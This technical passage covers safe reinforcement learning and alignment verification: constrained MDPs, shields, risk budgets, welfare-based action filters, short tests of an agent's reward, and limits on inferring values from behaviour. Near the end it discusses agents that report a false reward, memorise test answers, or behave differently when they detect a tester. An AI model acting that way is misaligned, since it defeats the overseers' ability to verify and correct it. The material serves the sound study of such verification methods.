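In a constrained MDP, every action has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward. The aim is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected discounted cost is at most a limit b. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), describes this as the most popular way to model safety in reinforcement learning.

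Return and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure. If they share a discount factor, we can therefore find the best policy with a linear programme whose unknowns are the entries d(s, a):

maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b,
- Σₐ d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a) for every state s′,
- d(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The second condition balances the visits to s′. The robot either started there or arrived from some state one step earlier, and the factor γ discounts for that step. Every solution is the occupancy measure of a policy, and dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of each action in s. According to Goodall and colleagues, the method is exact but becomes intractable somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 states.

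On the six-cell grid, the only choice that matters is at the start cell, where the robot can move right onto the flower bed or down to the path. If we treat the flower penalty of 1 as a cost, crossing has return 9 and cost 1, and the path has return 7.29 and cost 0. With a limit of 0.1, the linear programme gives a policy that crosses with probability 0.1, for a return of 7.461. The average cost meets the limit exactly, but the robot still does the full damage to the flowers in one delivery out of ten.

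The same limit would allow an accident with a cost of 100 once in every thousand deliveries. Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.9, a robot that waits 22 steps and then always crosses the flowers has an expected discounted cost of 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, which is also within the limit.

For larger problems, many learners subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when below. On the grid, the robot always crosses if λ is below 1.71 and never crosses if it is above, the same threshold as for the ethical weight. No value of λ makes crossing one time in ten the only optimal choice. Goodall and colleagues warn that such methods often break the limit during training as their updates move in and out of the permitted region. Setting the limit to the lowest attainable cost avoids the trade-off but gives the constraint the same strict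 priority as in lexicographic methods.

### Removing unsafe actions

A shield is a component that blocks actions which would break a stated safety requirement. In the simplest kind, the designer labels some states unsafe and tolerates no risk of reaching them. The tutorial gives a procedure for finding the safe actions:

1. Delete the unsafe states.
2. Delete any state where every action might lead to a deleted state, and repeat until nothing changes.
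3. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

An agent that starts in a remaining state can do anything the shield allows without reaching an unsafe state. In the corridor with two doors, the procedure removes the door to the lift shaft, and the robot can safely learn the rest by trial and error. But the designer has to know which door leads to the shaft, whereas an agent with a mentor can find out by asking.

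Zero tolerance can also leave the agent with nothing useful to do. Suppose trampling the flowers and bursting the gas pipe under Path B both count as unsafe. Each step onto Path B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting the pipe, so the shield blocks both routes and the robot never delivers a parcel.

### A budget of risk

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) allow the agent a probability of at most p of ever reaching an unsafe state during a run. The designer must know the transition probabilities that matter for safety, but not the reward. In their version of Pac-Man, the designer must model the ghost but not the coins.

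1. **Compute the lowest possible risk.** Let β(s) be the smallest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s that any policy can achieve. It is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies β(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′). Applying this equation repeatedly, starting from zero in the safe states, approaches β from below, but an underestimate would make the shield too permissive. The authors therefore use interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound, and build the shield from that bound.
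2. **Give the agent a budget.** Each state becomes a pair (s, q), where q is the risk the agent may still take. It starts at p.
3. **Let the agent divide the budget.** With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to every state it might reach next. Each budget must be at least β for that state, and their probability-weighted average must be at most q. If the agent randomises between actions, the average includes that randomness. The shield allows only choices that meet these conditions.
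4. **Train the agent.** Any reinforcement learning algorithm can now look for the policy with the highest return.

On average the budget never rises, and it equals 1 in every unsafe state because β is 1 there. The probability of having reached an unsafe state by any given step is therefore at most the average budget at that step, which is at most p. This proof of safety doesn't depend on what the agent is rewarded for or has learned, so the bound holds for an untrained agent in its first run as well as for a trained one.

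However, the bound applies to each run separately. With p = 1%, a robot that trains for 10,000 runs could cause up to 100 violations on average without exceeding the bound. Limiting the risk to 1% over all of training would require treating training as a single long run.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if β is exact, the best policy behind the shield is the best of all policies with a risk of at most p. But that policy takes any risk within this limit that increases its expected reward. With p = 1% and both hazards on the grid, the robot usually takes the path, which carries a risk of only 0.1%. It uses the rest of the allowed risk to cross the flower bed in 0.9% of deliveries, because crossing is quicker. Lowering p to 0.1% stops the crossings.

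The tutorial has a more extreme example, with a tolerance of 50%. The agent's first move leads to one state with probability 0.1 and to another with probability 0.9. In the more likely state, breaking the rule earns a reward of 1,000 instead of 1. The agent breaks the rule only in that state, on 56% of its visits (0.5/0.9).

In tests on environments with 81 to more than 100,000 states, the shielded agents stayed within the bound throughout training. They also clearly outperformed agents trained with two standard methods for constrained problems. All the agents used neural networks. With the shield, each state includes a budget that can be any number between 0 and 1, so a table could not list every state. The convergence theorem for Q-learning therefore doesn't apply, but the safety bound doesn't depend on it.

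### When the agent has to learn the risks

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, propose a method that keeps the table and can work without a known model. The agent has one Q-table for its task and another for a backup policy, which ignores the task and tries only to minimise the probability of a violation. At each step t, the agent does the following:

1. It picks an action using the task table.
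2. It estimates the risk of taking that action and then following the backup policy for good.
3. If the risk is below an allowance εₜ, it takes the action. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action and moves the rejected action's entry in the task table towards 0. The method assumes that no reward is negative, so 0 is the lowest possible value and the agent learns to stop proposing that action.

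The per-step allowances must add up to at most ε, the tolerated risk for the run. If ε is 1% and a run has 20 steps, equal allowances are 0.05% each. The robot can then never step onto the gas pipe, even though the path's total risk is only 0.1%. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that equal allowances are typically too cautious, and describe an alternative that keeps a running budget and subtracts only the immediate risk of each step.

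Their safety theorem seems to count some of the risk budget twice. Each action the agent takes from its task table adds at most εₜ to the risk it would face under the backup policy. The total risk is therefore at most the sum of the εₜ plus the backup policy's risk at the start. But the theorem bounds the total risk by ε even if the backup policy's risk at the start is almost ε.

Suppose ε is 10% over ten steps, with an allowance of 1% per step, and the first step has an unavoidable risk of 9%. The agent takes that step under the backup policy. If it then takes an optional risk of 0.9% on each of the other nine steps, its total risk is about 16%, which exceeds ε. Subtracting the initial risk from ε before setting the allowances would fix this.

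The method comes in three versions:

| Version | How the agent estimates risk | When the safety guarantee applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Computes it from known transition probabilities | From the start of training |
| Model-based | Counts the transitions it observes and computes the risk over the next H steps | After enough visits to every state-action pair |
| Model-free | Learns the risk over the next H steps directly | In the limit |

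The model-free version works much like Q-learning, without estimating transition probabilities. It keeps a table of risks for each number of steps remaining. After each move, it shifts the relevant entry towards 1 if the new state is unsafe, and otherwise towards the new state's risk under the backup policy with one step fewer remaining.

Both learned versions assume that if an action is too risky, the danger appears within H steps. This is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop in time, but much less so for a slow gas leak.

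They also have to take dangerous actions to learn that they are dangerous. For the model-based version, the required number of visits to each state-action pair is of order

(H/ε′)² S log(SA/δ),

where ε′ must be smaller than the allowance. On the six-cell grid with H = 20, an allowance of 0.05% and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 59 billion visits if we set the unspecified constant to 1. The robot would burst the gas pipe about 59 million times before the guarantee applied. That may be acceptable in a simulator, if the simulator has the right probabilities.

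The learned versions did far better in tests than one would expect from this number. They reached the required safety level in almost all of the tabular tests, but Goodall and Belardinelli measured safety over the last 100 training runs, so the results leave out any harm the agents did earlier. The exact version also earned more reward than probabilistic shielding in all four environments where they compared the two. In one, its agent crossed a bridge over lava every time, while the agent with the probabilistic shield crossed it 93% of the time. Probabilistic shielding has the stronger optimality theorem, but its agent has to learn how to divide a budget as well as how to act.

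### Alignment with a society

The limits so far come from a designer. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, derive theirs from the welfare of everyone affected. They imagine an agent that makes public decisions, such as setting tax rates. Person i assigns each state s a utility uᵢ(s), and the welfare of a society of N people is a power mean of their utilities:

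W(s) = ((1/N) Σ uᵢ(s)^q)^(1/q).

When q = 1, W is the average utility. Lower values of q give more weight to people who are worse off, and as q tends to minus infinity, W becomes the utility of the worst-off person. The formula comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. Power means are the only options under some technical assumptions and a few axioms, such as treating everyone alike and respecting unanimous preferences. The choice of q depends mostly on how far we can measure and compare different people's utilities.

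Berdoz and Wattenhofer call an agent aligned if it maximises expected discounted welfare. A policy is probably approximately aligned if, from any given state, its expected welfare is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. This resembles the ε-value alignment of Brown and colleagues, but it uses social welfare as the true reward and allows failure with probability at most δ.

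They prove that such a policy exists if the agent has a sufficiently accurate world model, meaning an estimate P̂ of the true transition probabilities P. For every state and action, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to P̂, a standard measure of how badly P̂ predicts what really happens, must be below

ε² (1 − γ)⁶ / (8U²),

where U is the difference between the highest and lowest possible utility. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, so total welfare lies between 0 and 10, and let ε = 1. The bound is then 0.000000125. If a policy has a 50% chance of causing a recession, the model must put that chance between 49.975% and 50.025%. If the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite and the condition fails.

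The proof constructs a policy that simulates many possible futures for each action, asks a random sample of people how satisfied they would be in the simulated states, and picks the action with the best average. The number of simulations doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. With four actions and the values above, the theorem's settings require more than 10⁷⁰⁰ simulated moves, even with a perfect model. In a society of ten million, the agent would have to poll over 99% of people about each simulated state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer concede that such policies are unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions.

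### Keeping a good future possible

They therefore define a weaker property. A policy is safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action it might take leaves society in a position from which the best policy could still achieve an expected welfare of at least ω. The agent itself doesn't have to achieve ω, so a government that never ruins the country can satisfy this definition indefinitely without ever improving conditions.

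To make an existing agent safe, they estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action followed by the best possible policy, and allow the action only if the estimate is at least

U_max + γω + α.

Here U_max is the highest possible utility and α is a margin for errors in the estimate. Because the immediate welfare from an action is at most U_max, a true value of at least U_max + γω means that the discounted welfare still achievable afterwards is at least γω. The filter works for any agent, including one built on a language model, because it only examines proposed actions.

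This guarantee still holds if the world model is poor, but the margin is larger. If ω = 5 in the example above, the threshold is 5.5 before the margin is added. If the model predicts 51% for events whose true probability is 50%, the margin is at least 2. If it predicts 53%, the margin is at least 6 and the threshold exceeds 10, the highest welfare possible, so the filter blocks every action. Blocking every action may itself cause harm, for example if a country needs the agent to set its budget.

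### Requirements that someone can state

Shields enforce only the values that someone could state as a requirement. If the designer forgets the gas pipe, the shield won't protect it. The agent also still maximises its reward wherever the requirement leaves it a choice.

Requirements can cover more than which cells to avoid. Goodall and colleagues explain how to extend the MDP's state with a monitor, a small machine that records the relevant part of the past. For the robot that must treat visitors from two towns alike, a monitor can record whether the last visitor got a short or a long service, and a shield can then block any change in service length.

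Shielding works for any requirement that a finite memory can track and whose violations become certain after finitely many steps. "Deliver the parcel eventually" doesn't qualify, because the robot can always deliver it later, but "deliver it within 30 steps" does. Without such a deadline, the shield allows the robot to stand still forever.

The main reply to the objection is that people can check a stated requirement. An inspector can calculate the probability that a fixed policy in a finite MDP violates it by solving a set of linear equations, one for each combination of state and monitor memory. This doesn't require knowing how the agent was trained or what reward it pursues. People who disagree with the requirement can also read it and argue about it, which is much harder with a learned table of rewards.

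This is a good argument for using shields against a few disasters that people can name and model. It doesn't help with the forgotten pipe, because the inspector's equations will show no risk from a pipe missing from the model. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter can catch harms that nobody listed, since people report how satisfied they would be with whole states of society. But it too can evaluate only the futures that its world model predicts.

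## Testing whether a trained agent is aligned

Brown and colleagues propose checking whether an agent is aligned with a person's values without knowing how it was trained, just as an inspector can check it against a stated requirement. They aim for a short list of questions that only an aligned agent answers correctly. They compare the check to a driving test, in which an examiner picks a few situations that reveal whether someone can drive.

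### What passing should mean

As before, a policy is exactly aligned if it is optimal under the human's reward, and ε-aligned if its regret is at most ε in every state.

The exact tests assume that the agent is rational, meaning it has its own reward function and follows a policy that is optimal under it. If it has several optimal policies, the tester can't tell which one it will follow. A rational agent therefore counts as aligned only if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's. An agent whose reward is zero everywhere fails, because every policy is optimal under that reward, including those that are suboptimal under the human's.

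The agent's reward function doesn't have to equal the human's. Doubling all the human's rewards would lead to the same behavior, as would many less obvious changes, so the test has to accept agents with any of these reward functions.

### Cutting up the space of weights

Suppose rewards are weighted sums of known features, such as parcels delivered and flower beds trampled. The human and the agent use the same features but may weight them differently. Let w be the vector of the human's weights, and let Φ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as the human would. The value of that choice to the human is w · Φ(s, a).

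If a is the human's best action in state s and b is any other action, then

w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.

The weight vectors that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is all the points on one side of a plane through the origin. Each of the human's preferences gives one such half-space, and the test checks whether the agent's weights w′ lie in all of them.

If the human has a single best action in each state, an agent passes the test exactly when it is aligned. When w′ satisfies every inequality, any single departure from the human's policy also loses value under the agent's reward. The human's policy is then the agent's only optimal policy, so a rational agent follows it. If w′ breaks an inequality, some departure is at least as good for the agent as the human's choice, so the agent has an optimal policy that the human would reject.

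### Three places and two questions

Suppose the delivery robot can start in a courtyard, a garden or a hallway, and its first move commits it to a route. The courtyard is the six-cell grid from before, the garden has a longer detour of six moves, and the hallway has no flowers. The human gives 10 for a delivery and subtracts 2 for trampling a flower bed, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

| Place | Human's choice | Deliveries, tramplings | Alternative | Deliveries, tramplings |
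| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courtyard | Take the path | 0.729, 0 | Cross the flowers | 0.9, 1 |
| Garden | Cross the flowers | 0.9, 1 | Take the detour | 0.590, 0 |
| Hallway | Deliver | 0.9, 0 | Stand still | 0, 0 |

Let the agent give d for a delivery and subtract p for a trampling. It agrees with the human under these conditions:

- in the courtyard, if 0.729d > 0.9d − p, which means p > 0.171d,
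- in the garden, if 0.9d − p > 0.590d, which means p < 0.310d,
- in the hallway, if 0.9d > 0, which means d > 0.

The courtyard and garden conditions together require 0.171d < 0.310d, which is true only if d is positive. An agent that passes both must therefore also pass in the hallway, so the tester can drop the hallway question. In larger problems, a linear programme can be used to test whether each inequality is redundant, meaning that no weights violate it while satisfying all the others.

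An agent with d = 10 and p = 2.5 passes, although its penalty differs from the human's. An agent with p = 1 fails in the courtyard, and one with p = 4 fails in the garden.

The test is short only when a few features capture everything the person cares about. With two features, at most two questions remain after redundant ones are removed, however many states there are. With three or more, there is no fixed limit. If the reward can be any table, removing redundant questions may not shorten the test. On the six-cell grid, the human's policy gives 15 inequalities, the same 15 that a demonstration gives in inverse reinforcement learning. An unrestricted reward table can violate any one of them while satisfying the other 14, so none is redundant.

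### What the tester can ask

The number of questions also depends on which questions the agent can answer. For k features:

| Access | Method | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward weights | Check the inequalities directly | 1 |
| Rewards | Solve linear equations for the weights | At most k |
| Optimal values | Work out rewards from values, then the weights | Values at the chosen states and at their possible successors |
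| Preferences between runs | Ask the agent to make each comparison | One per remaining inequality |
| Actions only | Compare them with the human's best actions | Up to one per state |

A tester with access to values recovers the reward by rearranging the Bellman equation. The reward for an action is the action's value minus the discounted expected value of the next state, so the tester must know the transition probabilities.

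Actions give the least information, because what an agent does now depends on what it plans to do later. Unless the tester checks every state, a test based on actions is usually a heuristic. One heuristic is to ask only in critical states, where a wrong action would greatly reduce the human's return. A wrong choice reduces that return by 9 in the hallway, 1.10 in the garden and 0.29 in the courtyard. A tester who ignores reductions below 1 would keep the redundant hallway question and drop the courtyard one, so a robot that gives no weight to flowers would pass.

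This is a mistake if the goal is exact alignment, but a reasonable shortcut if a regret of 0.29 is acceptable. A robot can repeat a small mistake at every step, so its regret can reach 1/(1 − γ) times the value lost by one mistake. A tester who wants regret below ε can therefore ignore only the states where every wrong action loses at most ε(1 − γ) in value. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, that limit is 0.1.

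Often nobody can write down the human's weights, but the tester can instead ask the person to compare pairs of runs and use the answers as the cuts. Someone who would take the path in the courtyard and cross in the garden has supplied the whole test above without naming a penalty. Passing shows agreement only on what follows from the comparisons the person was asked to make. If the tester had asked only about the courtyard, an agent with a penalty of 1,000 would pass and then take absurd detours elsewhere.

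### Infinitely many environments

A robot that passes the test in one building may fail it in another. Suppose the robot has a penalty of 2.5 and the detour takes five moves. Crossing is better when the penalty is below 2.44, so the human crosses but the robot takes the detour, which leaves the human 0.44 worse off.

Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a tester can verify exact or approximate alignment across infinitely many environments with a constant number of queries. If the tester can read the agent's reward weights, one query is enough, because weights proportional to the human's give the same optimal policies in every environment.

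A test that only observes policies is harder to design. We assume all the environments share the same states and rewards but may differ in their actions and transitions. We scale the human's rewards so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, and build two artificial environments.

1. In one world, the agent can stay in state s forever or enter a lottery. The lottery sends it permanently to the best state with probability r(s) − ε, and otherwise to the worst. If the agent stays, its own scaled reward for s is at least r(s) − ε.
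2. In the other world, the probability is r(s) + ε. If the agent enters the lottery, its reward for s is at most r(s) + ε.

Each world offers this choice in every state, so two complete policies are enough to show that the agent's whole reward function is within ε of the human's. (One extra choice checks that the agent prefers the best state to the worst.) The value of any policy therefore differs by at most ε/(1 − γ) between the two reward functions, and the agent's regret in any environment with these states is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the regret is at most 0.2, where the highest possible value is 10.

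The number of queries is constant only because each query returns an entire policy. With a million states, the tester must still check two million choices. The tester must also be able to put the agent in worlds that could never exist, such as one where a coin toss decides whether the agent stays on a flower bed forever. The agent must plan optimally in these worlds.

### How well the short tests work

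Brown and colleagues tried heuristic and approximate tests in a wide range of gridworlds and in a simulated driving task with continuous states. A test can err by passing a misaligned agent or by failing an aligned one. *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* (Panigrahi and Patnaik, 2022) re-implements the gridworld tests and adds rewards that are not linear in the features and a larger set of actions. It reports high accuracy and low rates of both kinds of error with few questions.

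A low error rate can still be misleading if aligned agents are rare. If we choose the weights d and p in a uniformly random direction, only about 2% of agents are aligned in all three places. A test that wrongly passed 2% of the misaligned agents would then pass about as many misaligned agents as aligned ones. Carefully trained agents should be aligned more often than random ones. But their mistakes are probably subtler, so a test's results on random weights are weak evidence of how often it would catch them.

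### An agent that is not rational or not truthful

The short test depends heavily on the agent being rational. Suppose a robot takes the path in the courtyard, crosses in the garden and stands still in the hallway. No weights make all three choices optimal, so no rational agent behaves this way, but a badly trained one might. It would pass the two-question test, because the tester dropped the hallway question as redundant, and then lose 9 in the hallway.

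A robot can have exactly the human's reward weights and still have learned the wrong policy, so a test that checks only the weights can pass a misaligned robot.

Truthfulness matters most when the tester relies on the agent's own report. A robot can report a penalty of 2 but act as if the penalty were 0. A tester who observes the robot's actions avoids this problem in the states observed, but an agent can easily pass a two-question test by memorising two answers.

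For a fixed policy in a finite MDP, a tester can avoid both assumptions by checking every state. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) explains why this does not extend to complicated policies. It cites a 2025 result by Yao that verifying a strict safety requirement for a sufficiently expressive policy is coNP-complete in some settings, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

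Random spot checks take less effort. If a robot acts correctly in 300 randomly chosen states, the tester can be 95% confident that it acts wrongly in fewer than 1% of all states, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. This bound holds whatever the robot's reasons for acting, but the states where it acts wrongly could include some where a mistake is dangerous, such as at the door to a lift shaft.

Even a full check fails if the agent can tell when someone is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that good behaviour on a finite test does not identify what a system is aligned with if the system adapts to being evaluated. In an MDP, any visible sign of a test is part of the state. If a tester wears a badge while checking every cell of the grid, they check only the states that contain a badge. The robot's table may have different entries for the states without one.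 This is a practical concern because some agents behave differently outside training.

### Tests that also correct the agent

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, object that the 2021 test can detect a misaligned reward but not correct it. They also argue that it cannot verify performance in situations the agent did not meet in training. The second objection is fair for a test based on values or actions in one environment, but too strong for the theorem on infinitely many environments.

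In one example, a car learns from recordings in which drivers always stop for people walking dogs. It could have learned to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for either pedestrians or dogs, or for any object. All four rewards fit the recordings, but only the last two make the car stop for a dog on its own. When the car meets a person with dogs, the tester requests an explanation of its reward. The explanation lists how much each feature contributes, so before the car meets a stray, a low weight on "dogs" reveals that it would not stop for one.

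If the explanation is wrong, the person picks the better of two alternatives, and the learner discards the rewards that conflict with the choice. For linear rewards, Mahmud and colleagues show that removing a share x of the remaining ambiguity takes log₂(1/(1 − x)) comparisons of randomly generated explanations, so about seven comparisons remove 99%. A single correct explanation from the person would determine the reward completely. But for a linear reward, one form of explanation is the list of weights, and someone who could supply those weights would have little need for the method.

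The learned rewards led to safer behaviour than earlier methods did in most of the five small test domains. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), by the same researchers, leaves to future work formal guarantees that allow for a critic's mistakes.

*The Alignment Auditor*, a 2025 framework, uses a language model's responses instead of explanations to infer a probability distribution over the rewards that could account for those responses. A wide distribution means that many different rewards fit the evidence.

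### Sampling requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a guarantee that needs no assumption about the agent's reward or rationality. It describes what people want as a large collection of requirements. Each requirement has a set of situations, a way to score losses between 0 and 1, and a highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit collisions in hazardous situations and another might cover stopping at stop signs. Exceeding one requirement doesn't compensate for failing another.

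They measure a model's failure as the average squared amount by which it exceeds the limits. The question is how much worse this average is on all the requirements than on those used in training. To estimate the difference to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, their simplest method samples

8 log(4/δ)/ε²

new requirements and tests each on 1/ε fresh examples. It evaluates the training requirements in the same way. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples in total.

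The method needs several examples per requirement because chance can make a model appear to fail more often than the requirement allows. If a model fails 50% of the time on a requirement that allows a 50% failure rate, its true excess is zero. But ten examples will often show more than five failures, so the average squared excess is 0.0125. Testing more requirements doesn't remove this bias. A refined method tests many requirements roughly and a few thoroughly, so the number of examples needed grows as ε⁻² instead of ε⁻³.

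The bound holds for a model of any size, as long as nobody changes the model after seeing the test. But an average excess of 0.1 could mean that the model fails one requirement in ten as badly as possible. The new requirements must also come from the same distribution as the ones people care about, so the test misses any hazard that people forgot, such as the gas pipe.

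## Whether human behaviour reveals human values

The sample bounds for reward learning show how quickly more data helps when the learner's model of people is correct. But some uncertainty remains even with unlimited data, because different rewards can lead to exactly the same behaviour, and what people do also reflects their mistakes and ignorance.

### Two floors and two buttons

Suppose a robot works in a lift between two floors. Pressing T takes it to the top floor and pressing G takes it to the ground floor, whichever floor it starts on. The true reward is 1 for each step that starts on the top floor and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is always to press T.

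Now give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. This change is called potential shaping. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). All runs that start in the same state therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the optimal policies don't change.

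In the lift, let the potential be 10 on the top floor and 0 on the ground floor.

| Floor and button | True reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground, T | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Ground, G | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Top, T | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| Top, G | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |

Always pressing T is still optimal, so an optimal person's behaviour in this lift can never reveal which of the two rewards is theirs.

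Then an electrician swaps the wires, so that T leads to the ground floor and G to the top. Under the true reward, the robot should now press G. But under the shaped reward in the table, it receives 9 each time it presses T on the ground floor, so it stays there forever, with a return of 90 under the shaped reward and 0 under the true one.

The robot presses the wrong button because the table attaches the extra reward to pressing T. If the robot received the 9 for arriving at the top floor, whichever button it pressed, it would press G. But in the original lift, pressing T and arriving at the top always went together, so we can't tell from the data which of them the person values.

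### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) classify each kind of data by the changes to the reward that cannot be detected from it, even with unlimited data. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the state and action, which makes a further change possible. This change, called redistribution, alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but not their average.

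One common model of human behaviour is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)). The number β measures how consistently they choose the best action.

| Unlimited data | Changes it cannot detect |
| --- | --- |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choices of a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping and redistribution |
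| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to moves no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of runs | Changes to impossible moves |
| Noiseless comparisons of any pieces of runs | Changes to impossible moves, rescaling, and in some MDPs other changes that preserve the order of rewards |

Noisy answers reveal more about someone's values than perfectly consistent ones. As we saw with the Bradley–Terry model, how often someone prefers one run to another shows how much more they value it, whereas consistent answers show only the order. If someone always ranks the path above crossing the flowers, and crossing the flowers above bursting the gas pipe, we still don't know what chance of a burst they would accept to spare the flowers.

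As long as the environment stays the same, every source in the table except noiseless comparisons contains enough information to find an optimal policy. Combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each detects changes that the other misses, but Skalse and colleagues note that most sources miss similar changes.

They also prove that if the data cannot detect redistribution, the average learned reward for an action can take any value when a robot moves to an environment where that action's transition probabilities are different. For example, suppose a button leads to each of two floors half the time. Adding 1,000 to the reward for one outcome and subtracting 1,000 from the other leaves the average reward unchanged. But if the first outcome's probability rises to 51%, these adjustments raise the average reward for pressing the button by 20. Larger adjustments would have a larger effect, so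 even a tiny change in the environment can cause an arbitrarily large error.

This result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible, but potential shaping can still mislead the robot, as it did in the rewired lift.

### Watching people in more than one environment

A second environment can help here, as it did with the flower penalty. After the wires are swapped, a person who likes the floor will press a different button, while a person who likes the button will keep pressing the same one.

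Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that the person receives a bonus for randomness, with weight λ, and so takes every action with some positive probability. In a single environment, the rewards that explain a policy π are exactly

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + λ log π(a | s),

where V can be any function of the state. This is the earlier formula for compatible rewards with the loss L(s, a) replaced by −λ log π(a | s). On the six-cell grid, an optimal demonstrator left five values and 15 losses undetermined. A noisy demonstrator reveals the losses through how often they take each action, so only the five values remain free.

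Suppose two people share the same reward but have different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each gives one equation of this form for every state and action. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two decision problems are different enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. In the lift example, swapping the wires is enough. Any difference in discount factors is also enough, because a more patient person cares more about the floor relative to the button.

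*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when behaviour in two environments fails to identify the reward. This happens if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and a different one in the second gives the same reward table. For example, if a building has two separate lifts and an electrician rewires only one, the rewards in the other stay ambiguous.

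The two problems also have to differ enough for the answer to be accurate. If the discount factors in the lift are 0.90 and 0.91 and λ = 1, an error of 0.01 in the difference between the two people's log-odds of pressing T can change the estimated difference in value between the floors by 1.

A deadline can replace the second environment, because people put more weight on immediate rewards as the deadline approaches. On the six-cell grid, a person can stay at the start by walking into a wall and can reach every cell within three moves. One of Cao and colleagues' results then implies that, if we know what the final state is worth, we can determine the reward up to a constant by watching how a noisy person's choices change as a deadline four or more moves away approaches.

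The scale of the reward remains unknown because an optimal demonstrator makes no mistakes that would reveal it. But *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for a learner that can choose any environments. The algorithm finds the reward on d states to within ε using on the order of log(d/ε) environments. With ε = 0.01, increasing the number of states from 100 to 10,000 raises that bound by only 50%.

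### Values or mistakes

All these results assume that we know how people turn their values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The learner already knows the person's policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

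Every possible reward can be paired with a planner that produces the policy π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π. Someone who always takes a lift to the ground floor may want to be there and plan well, or may want to be at the top and always choose the worst way of getting there. Swapping what the lift's two buttons do wouldn't show which explanation is right, because under both the person would switch to the other button and still end up on the ground floor.

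The second explanation seems needlessly complicated, which might be a reason to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward.

1. We can compute the person's policy from any pair that fits it, by applying the planner to the reward. A program for the pair therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
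2. We can build absurd pairs from the policy with a few extra instructions. One has a reward of zero and a planner that ignores rewards. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that looks only at the next reward. These pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Take the pair that correctly describes the person. If we reverse the sign of every reward and change the planner so that it reverses them back, we get a pair that predicts the same behaviour and is almost equally simple.

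We therefore can't tell whether someone loves or hates something by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to describe all of the person's biases. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They do not prove that the correct pair is more complicated, but the argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

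Each step allows for a fixed number of extra instructions. In a tiny MDP, these instructions can be longer than everything else. A policy for the grid's five cells takes only ten bits to write down, so the simplest explanation depends mostly on the programming language. A complete human policy is so long that a few extra instructions hardly matter for the absurd pairs. For the reversed pair, a language might make "choose the largest" a little shorter than "choose the smallest", but that is a poor reason to believe that people want what they seek.

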